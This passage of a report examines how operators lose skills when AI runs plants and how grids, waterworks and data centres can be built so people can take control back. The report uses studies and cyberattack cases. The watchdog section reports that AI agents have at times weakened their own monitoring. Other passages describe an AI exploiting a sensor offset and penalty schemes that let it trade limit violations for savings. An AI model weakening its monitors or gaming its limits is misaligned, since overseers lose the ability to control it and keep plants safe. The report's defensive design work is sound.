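Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge adds that operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and that people taught only theory in a classroom will probably not understand or remember much of it. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and there was already some concern that later generations would lack their experience.

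Even operators who have kept their skills need time to understand what a system is doing before they can control it safely. On manual plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from an AI without warning has to do this while already in charge, so it takes longer to establish safe manual control.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because they rarely fail and so give operators little practice. Before AI took control of the distillation column in Japan, operators adjusted its two valves about every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 times a year across all shifts if the column ran continuously. In more than four years of AI control, the crews have missed about 140,000 of these chances to practice.

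Bainbridge's paper backs its argument with few measurements. Later research supports the claim that unused skills fade and shows that some fade much faster than others.

### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice and then retested them. Performance fell by 0.95 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the gap did worse than about 83 percent of people had done straight after training. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks such as problem solving (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and accuracy fell more (1.00) than speed (0.32).

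These figures are weak evidence about long gaps, because half of the results cover gaps of one to seven days and only three cover more than a year. The loss did not grow steadily with the length of the gap. It was 1.01 in the first week, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.27 after more than a year, perhaps because researchers studied different tasks over gaps of different lengths.

About 88 percent of the data also came from laboratories, where people have little reason to remember what they learned. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research more relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

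A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports about skills that involve movement. It estimates that people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice, and half the speed after about 13 months. An operator who is out of practice might therefore respond quickly but open the wrong valve, and colleagues could mistake the speed for competence.

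Emergencies may reveal more skill loss than routine tests do, because they seldom resemble training. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 2.07 when the final test took place under different conditions from the training, compared with 0.94 when conditions were the same, though the higher figure is based on only four results.

### Pilots who let the computer fly

People in those studies stopped doing the task altogether, whereas an operator who supervises an AI still sees the readings and can follow what it does. Airline pilots are in a similar position to that operator. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

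The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did not do significantly worse by hand than on autopilot during arrival, and they made few errors on the manual approach. They had more trouble after an aborted landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual modes.

Navigation was much weaker. None of the pilots regularly practised navigating without the computer, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but they made serious errors because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

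The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments fail. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something odd, but five did not check the other altimeters and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots triggered the stall warning, and half the group triggered it at least four times. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling readings in training did no better, possibly because their practice covered only a few familiar failures.

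About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But less capable pilots may be more easily distracted, which would produce the same correlation.

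The study cannot show how much skill the pilots lost to automation, because it had no comparison group that flew without automation and the pilots had not taken the same test earlier in their careers. Its results are consistent with Arthur and colleagues' conclusion that thinking skills are more fragile than physical ones. That is a concern for control rooms, where operators change a setpoint with a few clicks and the hard part is knowing which setpoint to change.

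### Restarting a simulated sewage plant

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports the experiment closest to a waterworks. In it, 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant by opening valves, waiting for tanks to fill and switching on heaters in the right order. They trained for two hours and had to start the plant again two weeks later without help. In between, some had a half-hour refresher, in which one group practised the start-up with a manual.

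The table gives the average amount of purified gas that the plant produced, in litres. Students who remembered the procedure produced more.

| Start-up task | No refresher: after training | No refresher: two weeks later | Practice: after training | Practice: two weeks later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One fixed sequence | 337 | 83 | 329 | 207 |
| Some steps depend on a temperature | 396 | 19 | 378 | 106 |
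| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 435 | 294 |

The table exaggerates the decline because it compares each student's best of four runs after training with a single first attempt later. The students were also beginners, and real operators can consult a manual. Still, a start-up is the kind of procedure that is rarely needed but essential. Without a refresher, the students did worst when they had to adapt the steps to the state of the plant.

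According to the theory that Frank and Kluge use, people keep a skill in memory but lose quick access to it, which would explain why a little practice helps. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) quotes Marina Klostermann, lead author of a review of skill decay in high-risk industries, as saying that even minor refreshers can be very helpful. However, an operator who suddenly needs the skill has no time for a refresher.

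### Doctors who work with AI

None of those studies involved AI, but a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues did. It looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel).

Researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. The share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent of 795 to 22.4 percent of 648, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each period lasted three months, according to Medical Brief, and all 19 doctors were experienced, according to The Decoder.

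This is the most direct evidence that working with AI can weaken unaided performance, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but once doctors had the AI, the patients they examined without it may have differed in other ways from those they examined with it.

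Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out, and the researchers describe an effect on "behaviour". Such a habit might wear off quickly, but it would still affect the first patients examined without the AI.

The AI in this study only assisted. Doctors still handled the camera and made the decisions, yet they found less when they worked without it. If the AI was the cause, a utility cannot assume that operators who approve every action will stay in practice at running the system themselves.

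Patients may still be better off overall while the AI is working. In a separate trial, *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius artificial intelligence endoscopy* (2024), doctors found an average of 1.56 adenomas per procedure with AI and 1.21 without.

### Newcomers who never learn

Experienced doctors and pilots already have the skills that relying on AI might erode. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using a software library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

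The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one), and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught the programmers how the library worked. This fits Bainbridge's claim that people learn a system by acting on it and seeing the result. The AI group's weakness at finding errors is also a problem for any employer who expects newcomers to learn a job by supervising an AI, because a supervisor's main task is to spot errors.

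Results varied with how people used the AI. Four programmers who let it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two who let the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may already have been more curious or capable.

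The experiment lasted about an hour, while learning to run a control room takes years. The assistant used GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that do the whole task, which is plausible because the learner would not have to think of a question.

### What only the old hands know

A well-trained operator can still be helpless at an unfamiliar site. In Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, a 2026 opinion column, Mike Karl recalls a night in 2003, less than six months into his first operating job, at a small water utility. A level sensor had drifted, so the pumps kept filling a tank until it overflowed. SCADA displayed an alarm, but nobody was watching the screen.

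Karl did not know how long the system could run with the pumps off, or what tank level would maintain pressure and leave enough water for fighting fires. The construction documents did not explain the operating levels, and the operations manager was also new. An excellent operator from another town would have had the same problem. This account is one person's recollection and does not involve AI.

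AI could make such gaps more common, because operators have less reason to learn or teach the right tank levels if software chooses them. As experienced staff leave, fewer people would then know those levels. Suppose an AI takes over at a large control room where everyone has experience of manual operation. Each year, 10 percent of the staff leave, and their replacements have never worked without the AI. If departures are random, 59 percent of the staff still have manual experience after five years and 35 percent after ten. The chance that neither person on a two-person night shift has that experience is about 17 percent after five years and 42 percent after ten.

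Retirement makes the decline faster. If the longest-serving staff always leave first, nobody with manual experience remains after ten years.

### What carries over to grids and waterworks

Grid and water operators learn and forget like everyone else, so the general finding that unused skills fade should apply to them. They also depend heavily on the skills Casner's pilots struggled with most, such as keeping track of a changing situation and recognising a faulty instrument.

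The rates of skill decline measured in other settings do not apply to control rooms. A grid operator who uses an AI forecast of battery charge still switches lines and handles alarms every day, and may lose only the ability to make the forecast. An operator who watches a closed-loop AI run a whole plant could lose far more. Control rooms also have crews, who can catch one another's mistakes, whereas the copilot in the flight simulator was told not to point out problems.

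Written procedures should help too, but Bainbridge doubted they would be enough. They cannot cover every event, so a plant relies on its operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence.

Some operators may keep up their manual skills without telling anyone. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. A company that judged its operators' skill from official records would have missed this practice.

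A utility could measure deskilling properly by testing its operators in a simulator without the AI, once before installing it and again six and twelve months later. It would also need to compare them with operators at a similar site that had no AI, since staff and equipment change for reasons unrelated to the AI. The tests would have to include unexpected faults. Casner's pilots would have looked fine if the researchers had tested only their hand-flying. The companies behind the Japanese distillation column had much of what such a study needs, including a simulator and veteran operators.

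### Can operators learn new skills instead?

Some deskilling is harmless. Few people would worry that water operators cannot hold pressure steady by adjusting a motor from moment to moment, because a PID controller does that reliably. In *Building The Augmented Operator*, a 2026 column for water utility managers, Newton argues for training operators to supervise automation, question model outputs and protect water treatment when conditions change.

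Supervising an AI is a separate skill, but it partly depends on the skills needed to run the system without one. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people improved on the AI's results mainly when they were better than the AI at the task. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who learned with AI trailed the others most at finding errors, which Newton's operators would have to do.

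The old skills a utility can safely give up depend on how its system runs after someone switches off the AI. If the pumps return to a fixed daily schedule, operators need to know how to check and change that schedule. If operators have to adjust valves by hand, they need to keep that skill.

AI might also teach operators. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from an AI system built for learning than from an ordinary AI assistant. The system's advantage over an AI acting as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34, and could be due to chance. Because both comparisons were with other AI systems, they do not show that people learn better with AI than without it. The research covered law exams and programming, not control rooms. But like the differences among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the results suggest that what people learn depends on how the AI involves them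 in the work.

An AI could invent more varied faults for a control-room simulator than an instructor has time to write. This might help with a weakness that Casner and colleagues suspected in pilot training, where crews may see the same few failures repeatedly. But as Bainbridge pointed out, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

A utility could also use AI to preserve what its experts know, by having it question operators before they retire and search old logs for their decisions. In Karl's case, software with access to years of tank readings might have worked out the usual operating range. But there was no written explanation for it to find, and the usual range would not show how much water the fire service needed. Somebody would have had to ask the previous operator. The utility would also need to keep the answers outside the AI, or operators would lose them when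 they switched it off.

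## How can a system be built so that people can take control back?

Engineers can keep conventional controls running underneath the AI and have them filter the AI's commands before they reach the equipment. People can then take control back by setting the conventional controls to ignore the AI. Google did this when it let an AI run the cooling in several data centres in 2018, and other companies have since built similar systems. Published accounts describe handing control to another automatic controller in much more detail than handing it to people.

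### Google's data centres

A data centre's chillers, pumps and cooling towers carry heat away from its computers. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind gave operators an AI that advised them on running this equipment. It cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40 percent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the advice took too much effort and supervision to carry out, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand.

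The closed-loop version that followed repeats four steps every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use.
3. The AI discards actions that would break the operators' safety limits or in which it has low confidence, and picks the one that should use the least energy.
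4. The data centre's local control system checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including the confidence test and the double check. Software also checks continuously for broken limits and, if it finds one, switches gradually to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. The cloud and the site stay in constant contact, the older control rules remain on site as a backup, and an operator can overrule the AI or switch out of AI control at any time.

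Google also gave up some possible savings by confining the AI to a narrow operating range. Savings compared with past performance still grew from 12 percent at launch to around 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao don't say how often anyone used the exit, so their account explains the design but doesn't show how well it works when something goes wrong.

### Later cooling systems

DeepMind and Google next tried a related AI on the cooling plants of a university and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that the plants used 9 and 13 percent less energy under the AI than under conventional controllers from Trane, which partnered with DeepMind and Google.

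The conventional controller was in charge by default, and the AI could not control the building until an operator flipped a switch on the building's side. Control returned to the conventional controller automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either side could also remove the AI manually, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume control.

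To compare the two controllers fairly, the researchers alternated them daily for three months at each site. This meant switching back to conventional control dozens of times in routine operation, which is better evidence that people can take control back than an override that has never been used. The researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each change so that the previous controller's effects would not distort the results. Operators who switch off an AI should also expect its effects to linger.

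*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2,000-hour test of an AI in a commercial data centre. The AI saved 14 to 21 percent of the cooling energy without breaking any limits. It sets fan speeds and valve openings itself, so every fan and valve needs a standby controller.

The data-centre company Equinix puts a gateway between its AI and the local controls. In *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, Benitez (2026), an Equinix director, explains that the gateway blocks any recommendation that would take the site outside its safe range. The rest pass through without human approval. Benitez says that "dashboards are dead" because staff have no time to look at them. If so, staff would probably not notice a bad setting within the safe range.

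A newer system, from the company Phaidra, could make the fallback itself less safe. Phaidra's co-founder Jim Gao co-wrote the 2018 Google account, and *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik, 2026) dates the company to 2019. Its AI cools the computers that train other AI models. These computers' power use can jump to the maximum within seconds. According to a Phaidra press release (2026), conventional controllers take three to five minutes to respond, so operators keep the coolant colder than necessary as a buffer. Phaidra's AI monitors power use instead and responds in under 10 seconds.

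Phaidra says its system lets sites run warmer water. But a conventional controller that takes over at the warmer setting no longer has the buffer it needs. The site would have to cool the water first or let the computers slow down to avoid overheating. Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave are extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled sites.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings figures from different sites are not always directly comparable. Experience with learning controllers is also limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work with Trane as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says the use of such controllers in full-scale data centres is still at an early stage.

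### Limits on what the AI may command

A limit can apply to a command or to its result. Software can guarantee that the AI never sets a chiller's water temperature outside 40 to 52°F, but it cannot guarantee that the water in the main pipe will stay below 45°F, because that temperature also depends on the weather and on how much cooling the building needs.

For limits on results, Luo and colleagues had ten neural networks predict the outcome of each possible action. The AI could consider an action only if

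μ + σ ≤ limit

μ is the average of the ten predictions, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ. If the average is 44.2°F and σ is 0.5, the total is 44.7 and the action passes. If σ is 1.0, the total is 45.2 and it fails. However, all ten networks learned from the same data, so they could all make similar wrong predictions in conditions the data did not cover.

Writing down every limit is also hard. The building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list all their rules in advance. The final list had 59 limits on commands and 24 on results. Some conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Others blocked actions that the conventional controller was taking.

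Every limit on a result depends on a sensor. In one case, water in the main pipe could be no warmer than 45°F, and a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main pipe's. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F in the main pipe and saved energy. If the main pipe's thermometer had been the faulty one and had read too low, the AI could have sent out water that was too warm while the reading stayed within the limit.

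Designers can instead subtract points from the AI's score when temperatures get too high, as Zhan and colleagues did. Their AI broke no limits, but such a penalty allows an AI to trade a small violation for a large saving. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a safer method. The AI first learned to imitate existing controls, and software then corrected its unsafe actions. This led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did.

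An AI rewarded for saving energy will often run the plant close to its limits, because the most efficient settings tend to be there. In Phaidra's *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024), a fictional operator's diary that describes how the company's product works, the owner starts with tighter limits than necessary and loosens them after some months. The plant must be safe running at the final limits for weeks, even with several settings at their limits at once.

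### Watchdogs and safety systems

A watchdog is a separate program that checks the AI's inputs and outputs and returns the plant to conventional control if they look wrong. The simplest kind is a timer. For example, the PLC at a pumping station might switch to its stored schedule if five minutes pass without a message from the AI. This catches a crashed server or a cut cable, but not a working server that sends bad setpoints.

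Better watchdogs also check whether the readings make sense. Luo and colleagues found sensors that were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Their software caught many such faults automatically, but they discovered others only by monitoring the AI closely or after it had lost control. Designers cannot solve this just by making the checks stricter, because frequent false alarms would give staff a reason to disable the watchdog.

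The watchdog should run on different hardware from the AI, and the AI should have no permission to change it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents have at times weakened their own monitoring, so an override must not depend on anything the AI can alter.

The same applies to the safety instrumented system, which shuts the plant down at a physical limit. CISA expects manufacturers to sell more devices with AI that can modify how equipment is controlled. An AI that can rewrite a controller's program can also remove the limits stored in it. Many safety controllers have a physical key that blocks changes, but only if staff keep it in the "run" position. In 2017, intruders put malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where staff had left the key in the position that allows programming.

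### Handing over without a jolt

To avoid surges in the pipes when control changes hands, engineers use bumpless transfer, in which the new controller starts from the equipment's current position.

Suppose an AI runs a pump's motor directly, and a conventional controller stands by to take over. This controller sets the motor's speed, as a percentage of the maximum, to

20 × gap + S

The gap is the pressure shortfall in bar, and S is a running total based on past gaps. While the AI runs the motor, the idle controller may keep adding to S because it measures a gap that it cannot correct. Suppose the motor is at 70 percent, the gap is 0.4 bar and S has grown to 87. When the controller took over, it would calculate 8 + 87 and the motor would jump to 95 percent. To prevent this, the software resets S to 62 at the transfer, so the controller starts at 8 + 62, or 70 percent, and adjusts from there.

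A smooth transfer of control starts from the speed the AI has chosen, even if that speed is dangerous. An emergency stop therefore has to skip the smoothing, even though this causes a jolt.

Operators also need to see whether a person or the AI is in control. In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a sea wall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three people died. US investigators found that the crew had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control and did not notice in time that the plane was too slow. A control-room display could cause similar confusion if an AI runs four pumps and people run two. The label showing who controls each pump should come from the controller that commands the motor, because the AI's server might show "off" while the AI's last instructions are still in force.

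If the network or SCADA fails, people have to reach the equipment in time and operate it by hand. A switch on a pump's panel can disconnect the pump from all remote commands, including the AI's, and let a technician set the speed there. Manual control won't work if the panel's buttons also depend on the failed computer, or if a valve has no handwheel. Operating by hand can also bypass limits that exist only in software, so important protections, such as a switch that cuts the power when pressure reaches 7 bar, should be wired directly to the motor.

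### An off switch that works without the cloud

An off switch can either send the AI a stop command or make the local controller ignore the AI. Only the second kind works when the AI has crashed, the vendor's website is down or the internet connection has failed. Operators had this second kind of switch in the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied.

Some industrial equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA advises owners to ask whether a vendor's product can run on site or without constant access to its cloud. It also advises them to specify when AI features can be turned off and to give the operator control over disabling them. Phaidra describes a system that returns smoothly to local control if it loses its connection or an operator makes a manual change outside the AI's limits.

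A site that loses its cloud connection can keep its pumps running but still lose tools that its operators rely on, such as an AI that ranks alarms. CISA recommends an inventory of every AI component and anything that depends on one. Running the AI on site helps if the connection fails, but the utility may still need the vendor to repair or update it.

A cloud failure can also switch off the AI at many sites at once. If 200 buildings return to conventional cooling together and each draws an extra 50 kilowatts, the grid suddenly has to supply another 10 megawatts. This can cause trouble even if every site's fallback works perfectly, so the vendor should stagger the changeover where equipment can safely wait.

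### One pumping station, from trigger to return

Suppose a pumping station refills a tank with a floor area of 400 square metres, and an AI sets the pump's pressure every 15 minutes. At 1:00 a.m. the tank's level sensor sticks at 3 metres. The AI is holding the pressure at 3.5 bar, and the tank is losing a net 100 cubic metres of water an hour, so the true level falls by 0.25 metres an hour.

A watchdog in the PLC calculates the expected level from separate flow meters. By 2:00 a.m. the expected level is 2.75 metres, and the watchdog removes the AI's control because the gap between the expected and measured levels has reached 0.25 metres.

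| Time | Mode | What runs the pump | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2:00 a.m. | AI control | The PLC, at the AI's setpoint | Change the setpoint |
| 2:00 | Advice | The PLC, at the last setpoint, for up to five minutes | Recommend a setpoint |
| 2:05 | Conventional control | The PLC, on a stored schedule | Nothing |
| 3:00 | Hand control | A technician at the pump | Nothing |
| Next day | Diagnosis | The PLC, with a new level sensor | Nothing |
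| Next two weeks | Shadow mode | The PLC, on a stored schedule | Calculate setpoints for the log |

The five minutes of advice let the operator keep using the AI if the alarm was false. An alarm sounds and the screen shows a countdown. In this example, the AI still relies on the stuck sensor and recommends lowering the pressure to 3.4 bar. The operator sees that this conflicts with the flow meters and rejects the advice. If the operator were away from the desk, the PLC would switch to its schedule when the countdown ended. In a more urgent case, such as dangerously high pressure, the system should skip the advice period.

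The scheduled pressure is 4 bar. The PLC raises the setpoint by 0.05 bar a minute to avoid a surge, which takes ten minutes. The tank then gains 0.25 metres an hour, but the schedule relies on the stuck sensor to stop the pump when the tank is full at 4 metres. If demand stays the same, the tank will overflow about five hours later. A fallback should not depend on the same sensor as the AI, but older sites may have only one.

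Someone therefore has to measure the water level at the tank. The technician switches the pump to local control, sets its speed at the panel, and stops it when a colleague at the tank reports that the water is high enough. A utility with only one technician on call would need a gauge at the tank and another way for the operator to read it, such as a camera.

The next day, engineers replace the sensor and ask why the AI accepted a level that hadn't changed for an hour. They need a record of what the AI did and why it appeared to do it, as the HSToday opinion column *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* argues. CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that engineers can tell its changes from a person's. Engineers should also keep the false readings out of the AI's training data. The AI in Luo and colleagues' study retrained daily on all the data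 collected so far, so a similar AI could learn from a faulty sensor's readings by the next morning.

In shadow mode, the AI reads live data and calculates setpoints, but the software records them without applying them. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a test environment for data-centre cooling, recommends this step after tests in simulation and on hardware. Engineers can compare the AI's choices with the schedule at no risk to the town, but they cannot see what those choices would have caused. If the AI's setpoints would have drained the tank over three nights, the log would not show it, because the schedule keeps refilling the tank each night. A digital twin, a simulation kept synchronised with the real plant, could help if it represents the tank accurately.

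The AI can then return to giving advice, and after that to control within a narrow range, perhaps 3.8 to 4.2 bar during the day. A person should authorise each step, and the operator should be able to reverse it without calling the vendor.

### Approve each action, set limits or take turns?

An AI that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and an operator who spent two minutes checking each one would need 9.6 hours. Operators would fall behind or stop checking properly, and Google's operators had already complained about the effort. Human approval suits decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. TechTarget's *AI operating models* gives the example of an engineer approving the shutdown of a rack of computers.

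An envelope design lets the AI act freely within limits and alerts people to exceptions. If 1 percent of decisions set off an alert, the operator gets about three a day and can examine each one properly. But alerts can cover only the problems that the designers thought of. In the Trane buildings, 5 percent of the AI's decisions, or about 14 a day, were experiments within its limits. The screen should label these experiments, because an operator who doesn't know about them could mistake one for a fault, or learn to dismiss a real fault as an experiment.

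Operators in an envelope design also get little practice at the AI's job. Adaptive schemes address this by handing the job back to people from time to time, on a schedule or when their attention seems to be slipping. In 1996, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested both versions in a flight simulation. Participants watched an automated engine monitor while they did two other tasks, and they missed most of its failures. After they did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes, they noticed significantly more failures when the automation was turned back on.

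That experiment lasted 90 minutes and involved a simple task, so it does not show how often a waterworks should hand a pump back to its operators. If the AI took on more work whenever operators were busy, they would be least involved during an emergency, but handing work back to them then could overwhelm them. A fixed schedule avoids both problems if operators can postpone their turn. For example, they could set the pump's pressure themselves for one quiet shift every two weeks, with the AI in shadow mode and the usual limits still in force.

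## How can an operator keep and prove the ability to run without AI?

A utility or plant owner can keep the ability to run without AI by having staff regularly operate without it, and can prove it by timing them on the real equipment. Nobody seems to have published results from such a drill at an AI-controlled plant. The best evidence about sudden switches to manual operation comes from cyberattacks on conventional, non-AI computer systems in Ukraine, Norway and Pennsylvania.

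### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control-room computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Operators watched the cursors move on their screens as the intruders opened breakers, the switches that disconnect a circuit. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says more than 50 substations were affected. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American grid's centre for sharing security information, counts at least 27 but says the true number is probably higher. The attackers also corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even after recovering their computers.

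The companies sent staff to the substations to switch the equipment to manual and close the breakers by hand. SANS reports that this restored power in three to six hours, but does not say how many people it took. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, lost 30 substations at about 3:35 p.m. and had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 p.m. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely more than two months later. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks.

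Manual work was possible because the breakers had local controls and the companies had people to send. It also helped that a local power grid mostly stays as people leave it. SANS notes that losing SCADA does not by itself cut off anyone's power, which keeps flowing until something opens a breaker. Staff could close a breaker and move on, whereas operators of the Japanese distillation column would have to keep adjusting its valves. SANS also warns that utilities that depend more on automation might be unable to restore large areas by hand.

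### Norsk Hydro and the missing buttons

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, hit the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro. The company shut down all its network links and servers, which affected 32,000 employees in 40 countries. Most factories could keep producing because their machines were not directly connected to the company's computer platform, but the factories had lost their order books and customer lists.

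Claims Journal (2019) reported that most operations were at or near normal output by 5 April, though billing and reporting still lagged. Hydro says it worked around the clock with all available staff and outside experts, and that several of its business areas kept production close to normal through "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* reports that most of the group went without its usual computers for six to eight weeks, and that documented losses exceeded 800 million kroner.

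Some machines were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back and offered their expertise, though Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, would not go as far as the headlines that credited them with saving the company. He said that some factories had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

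Information mattered as much as skill. At Hydro's factory in Lichtervelde, Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the computer system had printed all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder. The factory ran almost as normal, while staff elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for customer details.

### A booster station in Pennsylvania

In late November 2023, hackers shut down the controller at a station that boosts water pressure for two townships near Pittsburgh, and an alarm alerted the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa. Lyngaas and Sgueglia report in *Federal officials investigating after pro-Iran group allegedly hacked water authority in Pennsylvania* that on-call staff found a blank screen, replaced a battery and saw the hackers' message appear. They shut the computer down and switched the station to manual. Four days later it was still on manual, and someone had to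 get up at three in the morning to turn pumps on or off.

Paul reports in *Cyber Attack On Aliquippa Water Caused $20,000 In Damage* that the attack caused more than $20,000 in damage and briefly affected water pressure. But the authority's general manager told CNN that service was never disrupted.

The station had a working alarm and a manual mode, and its computer network was separate from the authority's main one. The staff were probably used to manual work. Paul's *Iranian-Linked Cyber Army Had Partial Control Of Aliquippa Water System* (2023) quotes the authority's chairman as saying that its treatment plant, built in the 1930s, still ran mostly by hand. WHYY's *Cybersecurity at water utilities a national concern after Pa. water authority hacked* reports that the authority was already building an $18.5 million replacement, and that not every water authority has a built-in manual backup.

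An AI failure would usually leave operators with more working tools than these organisations had. If an AI only chooses setpoints, operators who switch it off still have their screens, alarms and remote controls. But operators might not notice a slow AI error, whereas these attacks were hard to miss.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

One proposal would require chemical plants to show that they can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. Each plant would first list the conditions under which operators should switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. These include problems with the AI, such as missing sensor data or settings that start to swing back and forth, and problems in the plant, such as a pressure close to the point where the safety system would shut the unit down. Operators could also do this when the AI's recommendations conflict with what they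 see for themselves.

The plant would also name the people in charge. The operator at the console could declare an AI emergency without waiting for permission. The shift supervisor would decide how long the AI stays off and whether to shut down the unit. Security staff would investigate the AI but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

Managers would then measure how long it takes to reach safe manual control, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes. They would also record errors made without the AI and the share of staff who had taken part in a drill. Once engineers had found the cause of the problem, the AI would return, first in shadow mode.

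In the proposal's hypothetical worked example, staff switch off an AI that has optimised a distillation column for three years. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but take considerably longer. One junior operator has only ever seen the column run without the AI in training slides. The example illustrates what a drill might reveal, but it is not evidence of how real crews would perform.

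There is no obvious reason to choose 72 hours, and the manual work in Ukraine, at Hydro and at Aliquippa lasted longer in every case. Still, 72 hours is six 12-hour shifts, so a plant could not pass by relying on one excellent crew. The test would also expose a shortage of staff. Suppose a water utility has three technicians, and manual operation requires one of them at a pumping station around the clock. They can manage three days by working eight hours a day each, with nobody left for repairs. Over several weeks, if each works 40 hours a week, they can cover only 120 of every 168 hours.

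A plant may not have to keep everything running. The Mail & Guardian column suggests that organisations define a "minimum decision capability", the fewest people, information sources, communications and procedures with which they could still make essential decisions safely. A waterworks might decide that it must maintain pressure and disinfection but can stop trying to save electricity. CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises owners to practise plans for either safe operation or safe shutdown.

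### How other industries keep skills in use

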